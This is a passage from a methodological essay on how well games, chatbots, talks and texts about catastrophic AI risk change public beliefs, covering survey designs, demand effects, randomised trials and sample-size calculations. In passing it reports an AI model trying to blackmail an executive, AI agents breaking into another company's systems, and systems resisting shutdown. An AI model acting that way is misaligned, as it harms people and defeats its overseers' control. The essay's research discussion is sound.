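The fund acknowledges on its Manifund page, more frankly than on its website, that it doesn't know the long-term outcomes, including how much people change their minds and whether they become concerned about the right problem. It says that measuring this properly would take a larger budget. Before the chatbot existed, Samin told a potential donor there that surveys of the fund's visitors would not be very informative because of who chooses to answer. The fund also includes in its record on that page that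 it changed the minds of three out of four people at an event for e/acc, a movement that wants AI to advance as fast as possible. Such people are a hard audience, but four is a very small number, and the result may not carry over to a website, which is easier to disagree with than someone talking to you in person.

### Failing a test that nobody has passed

Statistics about players can mostly reflect how a game was designed. Survive99 is a browser game in which players face five scenarios of social collapse caused by AGI, including one about losing jobs and one about a family emergency. Its maker, who describes himself as a builder, not an AI researcher, announced that 80% of players fail the job category and that nobody passes all five. He called the game a "stress test" for humanity's 1% odds of survival.

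Pass rates depend on which answers the maker accepts. If each scenario offered five answers and the maker accepted one, players who chose at random would fail any given scenario 80% of the time. They would pass all five scenarios only once in 3,125 attempts, so a few hundred players could easily produce no winner. Survive99 may score its players differently, but its maker has disclosed neither the scoring rule nor the number of players. Without that information, nobody can tell whether players failed because they were unprepared or because the scoring was strict.

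The 80% failure rate doesn't measure players' chances of surviving a collapse caused by AGI. Nobody has lived through one, so there is no record of which choices save a family, and the maker asked forum readers whether his scenarios were accurate. He also said people won't act until they feel the risk. The failure rate may well make players feel it, but it doesn't measure what they believe.

### What a small team could add

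Most of these gaps are easy to close. A developer can record how many people start a game, how many are still playing after five minutes and how many finish, and can count visitors from AI forums separately. The developer can also publish how many people saw each question alongside how many answered it. With an explainer like *Map of AI Futures*, which already stores a reader's estimates in a web address, the developer could ask readers for permission to compare their first estimates with their last.

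A chatbot could replace its single scale with a few separate questions.

| Question | When to ask | What the answers would show |
|---|---|---|
| Which three events are most likely to cause human extinction within 100 years? | Before and after | Whether AI enters the list or moves up it |
| How clear and useful was the conversation? | After | Whether it helped, apart from whether it persuaded |
| Do most AI researchers think AI is more likely than not to cause extinction? | Before and after | Whether the user is better informed |
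| Which three events now? | A month later, by email | Whether the change lasted |

The first question is adapted from one suggested by a commenter on *We've automated x-risk-pilling people*, who had used it to test articles and videos. Because the question doesn't mention AI, it should reduce the demand effect, though less so the second time, when the user has just spent ten minutes discussing AI.

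He also recommended Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies, and said that a sample of 300 was not horribly expensive. If half the participants changed their answer, the margin of error would be about 20 percentage points either way with 24 people and about 6 with 300. Paying people also keeps bored or unconvinced participants in the sample who would otherwise leave early. Samin called the question a great idea and said he would look into Prolific.

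For little more money, a team could randomly assign half of those 300 people to a chatbot that discusses something else. Another commenter asked whether a chatbot would do just as well at convincing people that AI is no great danger. *We've automated x-risk-pilling people* leaves that question open, and researchers have since begun to study it with randomised trials of persuasive chatbots.

The commenter who suggested the survey also proposed judging campaigns by what they spend per person who changes their mind, rather than per minute of attention. If a click cost ten cents, one visitor in twenty had a real conversation, and one conversation in ten changed someone's answer a month later, each lasting change would cost $20. Of these three figures, the fund has published only the cost per click.

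## What before-and-after surveys found

On 11 March 2026, about 180 people attended a public event at Harvard about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. The organisers asked them the same questions about AI risk before and after the event. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports how their answers changed. The event was not a game, but it lasted about an hour, as long as many short games.

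### An hour at Harvard

Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that warns about superintelligence, spoke for about 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him for about 35 minutes and raised counterarguments he had collected from colleagues and from people in AI safety. He asked, for example, whether language models might be easier to align because they learn from human data. The audience asked questions for the last 13 minutes.

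The main survey question was how likely AI would be to cause human extinction or similarly severe and permanent disempowerment if companies could develop it "largely unimpeded". People chose one of seven ranges, from under 5% to above 95%. The answers are not forecasts, because someone who expects strict government limits could answer 70% and still think that a catastrophe will probably not happen.

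Among the 89 people who answered both surveys, 61% gave the same answer both times, 29 people gave a higher, more pessimistic estimate and six gave a lower one. Although most people's answers didn't change, the median moved from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range, or from 50% to 70% if each range counts as its midpoint. The average rose much less, from 50.5% to 56.9%.

A median can jump when very few people change their minds. With 89 answers, the median is the 45th in order. If 42 people chose a range above 60% before the event and three more moved up from the 40–60% range afterwards, the median would rise by 20 points but the average by less than one. More than three people moved at Harvard, but the average still gives a better idea of how much the audience's views changed.

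People who knew less about the subject changed more.

| Familiarity with the arguments | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

All of these groups gave similar estimates before the event, so a lower starting point doesn't explain why the newcomers' estimates moved more. The arguments may have affected the newcomers more because they hadn't heard them before. But the organisers asked about familiarity only after the event, and people who had just changed their minds may have decided that they hadn't known much before. The fall among experts comes from only two people.

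The first row is the most relevant to someone making a game for the public. It covers only 15 people, nine of whom raised their estimate. With a sample this small, the share of similar people who would raise theirs could plausibly be anywhere from about a third to more than four-fifths.

### Why the audience matters

Most people would not spend an evening at an event about a book with that title. In a 2023 survey that asked AI researchers a similar question, without the assumption about companies, the median answer was 5%. The Harvard audience started at 50%, and even those who had heard little about the arguments arrived with high estimates. Dana, the invented nurse, starts at 5%. Success with the Harvard audience is weak evidence of how she would respond, because a speaker would first have to convince her that the danger was real, while much of that audience only had to decide that it was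 larger than they had thought.

The high starting point also left little room for change on another question. Before the event, 93% agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, and afterwards 96% did, a net gain of two people in a group of 89. Strong agreement rose more, from 73% to 85%. In a 2023 poll, 70% of American voters agreed with the same statement, as did about 40% of Harvard undergraduates in a 2024 survey. Running the event with those undergraduates would have been a much better test of whether it could persuade people who disagreed.

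The comparison also leaves out 40 of the 129 people who answered the first survey, because they didn't complete the second. Some may have left early because the event had not impressed them. If none of the 40 changed their minds, the share who raised their estimate would fall from 33% to 22%.

Kestin and Soares also acknowledge a possible demand effect, which the survey's anonymity may have reduced but could not remove.

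People also became more confident in their estimates, especially newcomers, and those who raised their estimates tended to gain confidence. Kestin and Soares take this as evidence that people had really changed their beliefs. It is reasonable evidence that people were not just being polite, but it does not show that their new beliefs were more accurate, because a misleading speaker can also make people more confident. The survey had no factual questions that could have tested accuracy.

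### Three minutes of reading

Noah Wilson, who wants to build a mass movement for AI safety, tried a much shorter intervention, asking 100 Americans to read one of four texts about AI risk. Reading took about three minutes on average. Twenty of the readers were his friends and relatives, and he recruited the other 80 through Prolific for $125.71. Afterwards, 79% said they were more concerned about catastrophic risks, and about 80% more supportive of federal regulation.

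Each text had 25 readers. One text explained superintelligence through an analogy about a young businessperson, and 13 of its readers (52%) said afterward that they had become moderately or much more concerned.

Wilson asked readers how the text had affected them after they read it, but did not ask about their concern beforehand. This is easier than surveying them twice, but the answers are much harder to interpret. A reader could sincerely say that an article had made her more concerned, then rate her worry at 3 out of 10, the same as she would have that morning. People do not always remember their earlier opinions well, and asking how an article affected them suggests that it should have.

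Wilson also misread his effect size for concern, a Cohen's *f* of 0.228, as proof that the reading had a moderate impact. The statistic measured how much the four texts differed in their effect on concern, so it would have been zero even if all four had raised concern by the same large amount. The differences were also small enough to be due to chance, as Wilson says.

In his results, a story about people gradually losing control scored highest for both concern and support for regulation, while an explanation of literal goals and instrumental convergence scored lowest. This is worth testing in a larger study. If confirmed, it would favor games that let players experience a loss of control over games that only explain the theory.

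A larger survey seems to have found much smaller changes. According to PulseAugur's *AI Impacts survey finds arguments on AI risk sway public opinion slightly*, an AI-written summary that may have lost important details, the research group AI Impacts showed arguments about AI risk to about 570 people. When people also saw counterarguments, more of them lowered their estimate of existential risk than raised it. Without counterarguments, estimates rose by 1.3% on average. The results also depended on whether people answered with a text box, a slider or buttons, so part of any measured change may come from the answer format.

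### Experts who hardly moved

In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) surveyed 111 machine-learning researchers, engineers and AI safety specialists, about a tenth of those he had emailed. (P(doom) is slang for a person's estimate of the probability of an AI catastrophe.) Participants rated nine statements, such as "We can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly", before and after reading a short text.

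He assigned the texts at random. Three were warnings: an excerpt by the AI researcher Stuart Russell, an older essay by the computer scientist Bill Joy, and a vivid account of the near future by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher. The fourth, a *Wired* news story about preventing malicious uses of AI, did not mention AGI or existential risk.

Concern rose slightly after the reading, but not enough to rule out chance. Readers reacted similarly to the news story and the warnings, so the rise may have had nothing to do with the arguments. The study could also have missed a real effect, because only 87 people continued past the reading, or about 22 per text if the groups were equal, and each read for less than five minutes.

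Field suspects that much scepticism comes from unfamiliarity with safety research. In his survey, 63% had never heard of instrumental convergence or knew only the name. Among those familiar with scalable oversight (ways of supervising systems more capable than their supervisors), 15% thought people could always turn off a misbehaving AI, compared with 41% of the others. But people who already worry about AI are more likely to read about AI safety, so concern may lead to familiarity rather than the reverse.

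The link between knowledge of AI and concern about catastrophe also depends on which knowledge a researcher measures. In Field's survey, the most concerned experts knew more about safety theory but slightly less about practical machine learning. At Harvard, familiarity with the arguments made no clear difference to people's estimates before the event. One of Wilson's texts was therefore too simple in stating that people who know more about AI are generally more concerned about catastrophe.

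Some of Field's readers criticised the material itself. One found "no evidence, just the usual dramatic narrativization of events", and others objected to extending past trends into the future. A game that begins with a superintelligence already running would probably annoy these readers for the same reasons.

None of the studies described so far tested a game. Some people become more worried after hearing or reading an argument, particularly if they know little about the subject and are willing to listen. A player may pay closer attention than a reader, or may be too busy managing the game's money and computers to notice the argument.

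### A game that taught people about bias

Researchers have measured learning from at least one game about AI, but its subject was bias in image generators. Ma, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *"GenAI Defaults to Bias!" Gamify AI Literacy through Reflections on Prompts*, tested ImaginAItion, a party game for three players. Everyone sees the same AI-generated picture and has 70 seconds to write the shortest prompt they can to reproduce it. The players then vote for the closest copy. A player gains a point for each vote received and loses one for writing the longest prompt.

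The penalty makes players guess what the AI will fill in by itself. One player described a smiling white man with a brown beard and a blue T-shirt, then learned that the original prompt was just "A man". Players can test their guesses by trying other prompts. Someone who typed only "mother" got a picture of a woman holding a baby, and another player wondered whether "father" would produce a baby too.

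In the study, 30 adults in ten groups answered seven open questions before and after six rounds of play. One question asked how image generators represent social and cultural elements. The researchers scored each answer as accurate (1), showing no clear understanding (0), or flawed (−1). A player who went from "I don't know" to a correct description of stereotypes gained one point, and a player who replaced a false belief with a correct one gained two.

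Accurate answers rose from 38.4% before play to 73.0% after. About 15% of the answers were flawed both times, and 5% went from no understanding to a flawed one. Players still rated the game 5.7 out of 7 for helpfulness, so these failures would not have been visible from the rating alone.

Accuracy rose by 42 percentage points among people who considered themselves novices and by 29 points among the others, but the novices started lower and had more room to improve. When Ma and colleagues calculated how much of the possible improvement each player had achieved, the averages were close, at 0.48 for novices and 0.42 for the rest.

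The study had no comparison group, so a ten-minute slideshow of the same pictures might have worked as well. Players also knew from the first survey what to look for, and they took the second soon after the game. Two researchers scored a tenth of the answers separately and mostly agreed, but one of them scored the rest alone. An outside scorer who did not know which answers came before the game would have been better.

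The result shows that adults can learn something true about AI from an hour-long game. It applies only partly to games about catastrophe, because players can check whether typing "CEO" produces an image of a white man but can't test a belief about superintelligence that way. The scoring method would still work for the parts of the argument about catastrophic risk that have correct answers, such as what instrumental convergence means or how models behaved in shutdown experiments.

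### Sixteen people and a deck of cards

Interviews can reveal effects that nobody thought to put in a questionnaire. For *Power and Play* (2024), Widder, Dabbish and colleagues watched three company teams and an activist group, 16 people in all, play *What Could Go Wrong?* for an hour and a half. The game pairs a technology, such as autonomous food delivery, with a complication, such as a blind user or a swarm of locusts, and players discuss the possible harm. The researchers interviewed 15 of the players afterwards.

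Players said the random combinations led them to consider harms they would normally have dismissed as outside their jobs. They also spoke more freely because nobody's project was being criticized. In one team, a card reading "Random Crashes" prompted a man to say that a robot he had worked on had killed its operator. His colleagues often discussed safety with him but had never heard this.

One player, however, had seen people discuss hypothetical harms openly in earlier ethics training, then become defensive when the conversation turned to their own projects. Widder and colleagues concluded that such games are unlikely to change products directly, though they may help employees find allies who share their concerns. This modest conclusion deserves some weight because one of the researchers, Nikolas Martelaro, had helped create the game.

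The study didn't score players before or after the game, or track what the teams later built. Its players had already discussed AI ethics together, so it cannot show how the game would affect people new to the subject. It does suggest a difficulty for games about AI catastrophe. A fictional laboratory lets players admit that cutting corners is tempting, but it also makes it easy for them not to apply the lesson outside the game. A survey could check for this by asking about real decisions, such as whether a company should delay a product, as well as about events in the game.

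### The missing results from tabletop exercises

The organisers of Intelligence Rising say they survey players before and after sessions. In 2020, Avin and colleagues had only preliminary findings on the game's value for training. By 2025, according to Gruetzemacher and colleagues, the team had evaluated the game with participants, but the results were still forthcoming. The AI Futures Project appears not to have published a survey of people who have played its AI 2027 exercise. For now, the evidence on how these exercises affect players' beliefs consists mainly of facilitators' observations and individual players' accounts.

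Facilitators are also well placed to repeat the questions weeks later, because they usually know who their players were. None of the studies of talks, texts and games described here reports doing this. Without a later survey, readers can't tell whether a change in answers lasted for days or years.

Suppose 100 people play a game about AI, and each starts with a 10% estimate of the risk of catastrophe. Immediately afterwards, 40 of them answer 30%, some because they are shaken by having just lost and others because they have guessed what the host wants to hear. The other 60 still answer 10%, so the average rises to 18%. Six weeks later, 35 of the 40 have returned to 10%, and the average has fallen to 11%. A developer who surveyed players only on the day of the game could truthfully report that the average estimate had almost doubled.

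A later survey can also mislead if only some players reply. If 50 of the 100 players answered, including all five who still gave 30%, the average would be 12%, and the lasting effect would look twice as large as it was. This could easily happen because people who are still thinking about AI are more likely to open an email about it.

News can also hide the fading. For example, a serious AI accident during those six weeks could raise everyone's estimate by five points, including the estimates of 100 similar people who never played.

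| Average estimate | Before the game | Right after | Six weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Players | 10% | 18% | 16% |
| People who did not play | 10% | 10% | 15% |

Six of the eight points lasted among the players, but the comparison group shows that the game accounted for only one of those six.

The later survey can also include questions that would make little sense on the day of the game. Dana could say whether she had discussed AI with her colleagues, read anything else about it or contacted a politician. She could also explain, without help, why an AI system might resist shutdown. If she remembered the explanation but her worry had gone back from 6 to 3, the game would still have taught her something. An effect could also grow over time if the game led her to notice news stories she would once have skipped.

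## What randomised experiments on AI messages and chatbots found

Researchers have run randomised trials of games about climate change and misinformation, but nobody appears to have published one on a game or interactive explainer about catastrophic AI risk. The nearest equivalent is *Thinking Like a Scientist* (Zhao, Michal and colleagues, 2025), a controlled study with 605 people on whether interactive simulations can build a critical understanding of AI in general. Learners tested hypotheses and watched how an AI system behaved, instead of reading an article or a static lesson. A developer could test an explainer about shutdown or race dynamics in the same way.

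The randomised experiments on catastrophic risk have tested articles and headlines. Others have tested chatbots that argue about politics. Both are relevant because most games contain text and the newest tools are chatbots, but neither had players make decisions and see the consequences.

### What one reading session changed

In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026), Hou, Hao and colleagues mainly tested whether describing AI in human terms changes what people believe about it. They gave 815 Americans with no background in computer science seven or eight pages to read. One group read articles about language models that included phrases such as nobody fully understanding how the models "think and make the decisions they do". A second group read the same articles with such phrases reworded, in this case to "the mechanisms behind them". Two more groups read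 paired versions of articles about recommendation systems, such as the one that suggests films on Netflix.

A fifth group, of 97 people, read a packet the researchers called "Doomsday". It contained extracts from a paper on catastrophic AI risks, a news story about the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton leaving Google to warn of the danger, and Anthropic's account of an experiment in which its model Claude tried to blackmail an executive. The researchers included this group to check that a single reading session could change opinions at all. Without this group, they could not have told whether anthropomorphic language had no effect or their survey was too insensitive to detect one.

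On five-point scales, the Doomsday readers' view of AI's effect on society became 0.40 points less positive, and their confidence in safety testing fell by 0.32 points. Their opinions about AI replacing human workers hardly changed. Hou and colleagues calculated Bayes factors, which compare how well the data fit a change and no change. The data fitted a change about 147,000 times better than no change for views of AI's effect on society, and about 37 times better for confidence in safety testing.

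Agreement that people might lose control of AI unexpectedly fell by 0.14 points after people read about AI systems seeking power, probably because the researchers changed the question to avoid repeating themselves. They first asked whether advanced AI might become harder to override, then asked after the reading whether people might be unable to turn it off at all, a stronger claim that fewer people will agree with.

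Random assignment offers a way around this problem, because all five groups answered the same later questions.

| Average change in agreement that... | Doomsday readers | Readers of the four neutral packets |
|---|---|---|
| People may lose control of AI | −0.14 | −0.29 to −0.75 |
| Testing can make AI safe | −0.32 | +0.13 to +0.27 |
| AI is good for society | −0.40 | +0.05 to +0.13 |

Agreement about losing control fell in every group, but it fell least among the Doomsday readers, so the warnings probably made them more worried than they would otherwise have been. A developer who surveyed only those readers would have concluded that the warnings had failed to raise concern about losing control, which was their subject.

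Hou and colleagues tested only the changes within the Doomsday group, not these differences between groups, so some of the gap may be due to chance. They also excluded people who got fewer than seven of nine reading questions right, which removed 3% of the Doomsday group but 19% of one of the neutral groups. Excluding people after the reading can make randomly assigned groups less comparable.

Anthropomorphic language made little difference. When Hou and colleagues combined the articles on language models and recommendation systems, the evidence favoured no effect on 12 of 13 outcomes and was inconclusive on the other. Stories of AI takeover are commonly criticised for describing AI in human terms. The review *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) suggests that such descriptions may make speculative agents and minds feel vivid, but that nobody has yet established how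 much this matters. Changing "the AI wants" to "the system is optimised for" throughout a game would probably not change what players believed after one session. But a character who talks and schemes for several hours may affect players more than a few verbs in an article, and Hou and colleagues caution that repeated exposure could have effects that their study missed.

The researchers also asked people to describe a picture of a chatbot conversation before and after reading. The Doomsday readers used more human terms the second time. The researchers call this strong evidence, but its Bayes factor of 2.7 is below 3, the minimum they set for moderate evidence.

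### Whether extinction stories distract from other harms

Critics such as the researchers Alex Hanna and Emily Bender argue that talk of extinction distracts from harms that AI already causes, such as biased decisions and misinformation, and that this suits technology companies. If they are right, a successful game about superintelligence could do damage even if it were entirely accurate.

Hoes and Gilardi ran three experiments with 10,800 people in total for *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). They randomly assigned participants to read five headlines, each with a short introduction, about AI's existential risks, its immediate harms or its benefits. A comparison group saw no headlines. They used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that the headlines would differ between groups only in topic.

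The table gives the average effect of the extinction headlines, compared with seeing none. The last experiment, in June 2024, repeated the main questions from the first two.

| Judgement | Scale | First tested | June 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI can cause existential harm | 1 to 5 | +0.28 | +0.25 |
| AI can cause immediate harm | 1 to 5 | +0.18 | +0.12 |
| Immediate harms are likely | 1 to 10 | +0.36 | +0.07 |
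| Immediate harms would have a large impact | 1 to 10 | −0.42 | +0.11 |

Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses in advance. If none were true, three or four would still pass the usual significance test by chance, so they applied a stricter standard that allows for this. Only the two results in the first row and the +0.18 in the second clearly met it. The −0.42, the only sign of distraction, narrowly missed the stricter standard and did not reappear in the larger experiment that followed.

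Participants in every group thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to do so. Reading about extinction made people take it a little more seriously without making them care less about bias or lost jobs.

This is good evidence about individual readers, but the critics also worry about institutions. A survey respondent can give every danger a high score, but a parliamentary committee with time for ten hearings or a foundation with a fixed budget has to leave something out. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* also points out that the experiments do not settle the effects on public agendas, funding and regulators' attention. It cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential plans for governing AI can make documented harms less visible.

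The effects were also small. A quarter of a point on a five-point scale is the average change if one reader in four moves up one step and the rest do not move. On a ten-point version of the same question, the effect was 0.31 points and did not meet the stricter standard. A game takes longer than reading five headlines and may have a larger effect, but these experiments give no reason to expect an hour of play to greatly change someone's opinions.

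### Jobs and children against extinction

Some people who worry about catastrophe think campaigns should begin with harms people can already picture in their own lives. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues make this case in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025), arguing that warnings of extinction have not produced a lasting public movement.

Trippenbach and colleagues offer three psychological reasons. People push away reminders of their own death. They underestimate exponential growth, so a scenario such as AI 2027 feels unrealistic to them. They also remember information better when they can connect it with themselves, which is hard to do with a takeover that has no precedent. The researchers acknowledge that they inferred these reasons from research on other subjects and have no direct experimental evidence that the reasons apply to AI.

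A survey of 1,063 Americans in October 2025 tested 18 messages, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, mental health, inequality, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. Each respondent saw 15 sets of four messages and chose which message in each set would make them most likely to act, for example by signing a petition, and which least likely. Messages about jobs scored highest, and those about children also did well. Existential risk came last overall, and last or second to last in most demographic groups, though people aged 18 to 24 ranked it fourth.

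These answers show which messages respondents preferred. The survey did not measure their beliefs before and after reading or require them to sign anything. If 3 in 100 people would write to a politician after reading about jobs, and 2 in 100 after reading about extinction, a large majority of respondents might still choose the message about jobs. They might do the same even if neither message led anyone to write.

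People in the researchers' focus groups cared deeply about jobs but rarely connected them with politics, and often thought it was up to them to retrain. People may therefore respond to the most popular theme by retraining rather than by taking political action.

Three messages are also a small sample of what could be said about a subject. A single message, about an AI therapist that made someone doubt what was real, sharply lowered the score for mental health. A better message about extinction might have scored higher, though probably not higher than the messages about jobs. Messages about weapons of mass destruction, which are also about catastrophe, did moderately well, so respondents may have objected more to vagueness than to the scale of the disaster.

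The two sets of results are compatible because they concern different outcomes. Hoes and Gilardi found that warnings of extinction make people take extinction more seriously. Trippenbach and colleagues found that people expect other topics to move them to act. Dana, the invented nurse, could read the Doomsday packet, decide that a catastrophe was more likely than she had thought, and still choose a message about jobs because her hospital had just replaced its receptionists with software. In both experiments, readers moved towards the warnings on several questions, which fits badly with the idea that people simply reject frightening messages.

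All of these data also predate the summer of 2026, so no participant had heard that OpenAI's agents had broken into another company's systems. A warning about loss of control may seem less abstract now.

Whether a game should focus on everyday harms or catastrophic risks depends on what its designer wants to achieve. Trippenbach and colleagues hope that anger about everyday harms will lead to safety tests, independent audits and liability laws, which would also reduce catastrophic risks. They admit that it might instead lead to age limits on chatbots. A game about a family losing its income could win support for a testing law, but its players would not learn why an AI system might resist shutdown. A designer who wants to explain that has to make it feel real.

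Games may have some advantages here. Incremental games such as Lantz's give players a feel for exponential growth, and a player who runs the laboratory has a personal connection to what happens to it. Nobody has tested whether this makes players more receptive to the argument about catastrophic AI risk.

An easier way to make a danger feel real is to show someone it harms. *If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid* reports on a study led by Tabi Ward, in which 1,794 people in the United States, Britain and Australia each read a short story about an AI risk such as deepfakes, harmful chatbots or the design of chemical weapons. Some stories followed one person who was harmed, while others used statistics to describe the size of the problem. Every story raised concern, but those about individuals raised it more, apparently because readers found them more vivid. In Lantz's Universal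 Paperclips, by contrast, people disappear from the screen as soon as the AI has no use for them. A designer could instead keep one of the AI's supervisors in view until the end.

This would probably make players more worried, but it wouldn't make them better informed. People judge how common something is by how easily they can think of an example, as Trippenbach and colleagues point out, so one memorable victim can make a rare accident seem frequent.

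### Chatbots that argue

A chatbot, unlike a headline, can adapt its argument to the person it is talking to. For *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, published in *Science*, Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues had almost 77,000 people discuss politics with 19 language models. Conversations dense with factual claims persuaded people most, but the claims became less accurate as their density rose.

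If 95% of a chatbot's claims were true in short answers of five claims, and 80% were true in long answers of 25, about one short answer in four would contain a false claim, while a long answer would contain five on average. Few users would check all 25 claims, and many would be impressed by the number. The false claims may be a by-product of the extra detail rather than what persuades users.

A developer who tests several versions of a chatbot and keeps the most persuasive one could therefore end up with the least accurate one. The maker of the AI Safety and Governance Fund's chatbot could guard against this by having someone check a random sample of its claims whenever he changes its instructions, and by rejecting any version that persuades more people but makes more mistakes.

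Chatbots can inform people without misleading them. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies advanced AI, found that chatbots raised people's political knowledge as much as searching the internet did. This suggests that someone like Dana could learn as much about AI risk from a chatbot as from ten minutes with a search engine. Search is therefore a better benchmark for such a chatbot than no information at all, because its users could have looked the subject up.

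Nobody seems to have tested whether a chatbot could convince people just as well that AI is no great danger, but experiments on political persuasion suggest that it could. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) told their chatbots to argue against whatever each participant believed, so people who opposed denser housing heard the case for it and people who supported it heard the case against. On average, participants moved about eight points towards the chatbot's side on a 100-point scale.

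Some of those eight points would have appeared without persuasion. People who give an extreme answer often give a milder one the next time, and here a milder answer looked like agreement with the chatbot. Still, if chatbots can move people in both directions on the same question, changing their minds is no evidence that a chatbot is right.

### Telling users what a chatbot is for

Orchinik and Rand mainly wanted to know whether a warning would protect people. Before talking to a chatbot, some participants read a short notice that language models can be "prompted" to persuade or manipulate, and may present information selectively. In the first experiment, 1,992 Americans discussed housing with OpenAI's GPT-4.1. In the second, 1,216 discussed one of 15 political questions with xAI's Grok 4.5, and some of them also learned which answer the chatbot was instructed to argue for.

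The warnings cut the change in people's attitudes by about 48%, with a margin of error of roughly 11 percentage points. Naming the chatbot's aim had no measurable effect beyond that of the general warning. In the second experiment, the general warning reduced the change by 3.2 points and the more specific one by 3.5, but these estimates are too uncertain to rule out a moderate difference between the two. The paper has not yet been peer reviewed, and the researchers did not report whether the protection lasted.

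The warning may have reduced persuasion by more than 48%. Suppose unwarned participants shift by ten points and warned participants by five, and four points in each group come only from extreme answers becoming milder. The total shift has halved, but the part due to persuasion has fallen from six points to one.

If this result carries over to chatbots built to raise concern about AI, about half of their effect could depend on users not thinking about the motives behind them. Readers of a campaign leaflet can see who printed it and make allowances, but a chatbot looks much the same whoever wrote its instructions. Many people also use chatbots as they would an encyclopedia, so they may not realise that one has been set up to persuade them.

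A developer might defend staying silent by arguing that the stakes are high enough to justify some concealment. But somebody who believed that fear of AI would delay cures for diseases could use the same argument to defend a chatbot that secretly reassured people, and users would then have reason to trust neither. It would also be strange to warn people about manipulative AI by secretly using AI to influence them.

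The other, stronger defence is that warnings may weaken true arguments as much as false ones. Orchinik and Rand tested political questions with reasonable arguments on both sides, and say researchers still need to find out how to limit manipulation while keeping the benefits of accurate AI. If a warning had made Dana ignore a correct explanation of why a system might resist shutdown, it would have left her worse informed.

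Even so, the drawbacks of honesty look bearable. The warnings did not clearly reduce people's trust in AI generally, which fell by less than one point in 100. If a notice halved the effect of the advertising campaign in the earlier example, each lasting change of mind would cost $40 instead of $20. The notice could say that the chatbot's makers think AI might cause human extinction and that the chatbot will argue for this view, and it could tell people where to find the best counterarguments. Any remaining persuasion would be more likely to come from the arguments. A game could carry a similar notice on its opening screen, although nobody appears to have studied the effect.

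### How to test a game

A sound trial of a game about AI risk would randomly assign people to three groups. The first would play the game. The second would read an article that made the same claims with the same examples and took about as long. The third would play an unrelated game, perhaps one about farming.

Comparing the AI game with the farming game shows whether the AI game has any effect. Both groups have spent an hour at a screen and answered the same questions twice, so neither screen time nor repeated questions can explain a difference between them. Comparing the AI game with the article shows whether playing adds anything to reading. If the game and the article raised worry by the same amount, the increase would be due to the message they share, and the article would have achieved it without months of programming.

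The researchers would measure knowledge, belief, worry and support for policies separately, before play, straight afterwards and a month later. The questions should be identical each time, because otherwise an apparent fall in worry about losing control of AI after a warning would be hard to interpret. The researchers would also disguise the study's purpose by mixing in questions about crime, health and the climate, and would not tell the markers which group each written answer came from.

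The number of people an experiment needs depends on the smallest effect the researchers want to detect. They usually express effects in standard deviations, a measure of how widely answers vary. If worry on a scale from 0 to 10 has a standard deviation of 2.5 points, an effect of 0.2 standard deviations is half a point.

With *n* people in each group, luck alone will make the difference between two group averages vary from one trial to the next. The typical size of this variation, called the standard error, is √(2/*n*) standard deviations. By convention, a difference counts as significant if it is more than 1.96 standard errors from zero. For the trial to have 80% power, meaning that it would detect a real effect four times out of five, the true difference has to be a further 0.84 standard errors above that line. An effect of 0.2 therefore has to equal 2.8 standard errors:

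0.2 = 2.8 × √(2/*n*), so *n* = 2 × (2.8 / 0.2)² = 392

That is about 390 people per group, or nearly 1,200 for all three. Halving the effect quadruples the number.

| Effect to detect, in standard deviations | People per group | Total for three groups |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 63 | 189 |
| 0.3 | 175 | 525 |
| 0.2 | 392 | 1,176 |
| 0.1 | 1,568 | 4,704 |

With 25 readers per text, Wilson could reliably detect a difference between two texts only if it was at least about 0.8 standard deviations.

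The last row matters because a game may be only slightly better than an article. If the article raised worry by 0.2 standard deviations and the game by 0.3, a trial with 392 people per group would detect the difference less than a third of the time. If the trial found no difference, the researchers should report that they could not tell which was better, not that the two were equally good.

The trial also has to start with extra people to allow for dropout. If 30% did not answer the survey a month later, each group would need 560 people, or 1,680 altogether. Hou and colleagues paid participants $16.50 for a session they expected to last an hour. At that rate, the main session would cost about $28,000 before fees, just over a quarter of the prize money that the Future of Life Institute offered in its 2025 contest.

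If the game had no effect, testing four outcomes would still give the researchers up to a 19% chance of at least one false positive. They should say in advance which outcome matters most, and publish all four whatever the results.

They would also have to count everyone they assigned to the game, including those who gave up. Suppose most players left within minutes, as the early testers of Project Basilisk did. If a trial compared only those who stayed with everyone who received the article, it would compare people who enjoy long games about AI with people in general, and the game could look effective without having taught anyone anything. Paying participants to finish would reduce this problem, but the result would describe people who are paid to play.

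## What trials of games about other dangers found

Researchers have surveyed thousands of people who played games about climate change and misinformation, and tested some of those games in randomised experiments. The results give a rough idea of how much a game about AI could achieve, and which claims of success fail when tested against a comparison group.

### Negotiating over the climate

World Climate resembles Intelligence Rising, except that a scientific model calculates what happens to the planet. Players join one of six delegations: the United States, the European Union, China, India, other developed nations and other developing nations. The facilitator plays a senior United Nations official and opens with a short talk on climate change. Each delegation then decides when its emissions will peak, how fast they will fall afterwards, how much forest to protect or plant, and how much money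 to give to or request from an international climate fund.

After the delegations have bargained and made speeches, the facilitator enters their pledges into a simulator called C-ROADS, which shows the expected temperature in 2100 in about a second. The aim is to keep warming well below 2°C. In the experience of Rooney-Varga, Sterman and colleagues (2018), who describe the game in *Combining role-play with interactive simulation to motivate informed climate action*, the first round of pledges always falls short, often leading to about 3.3°C of warming.

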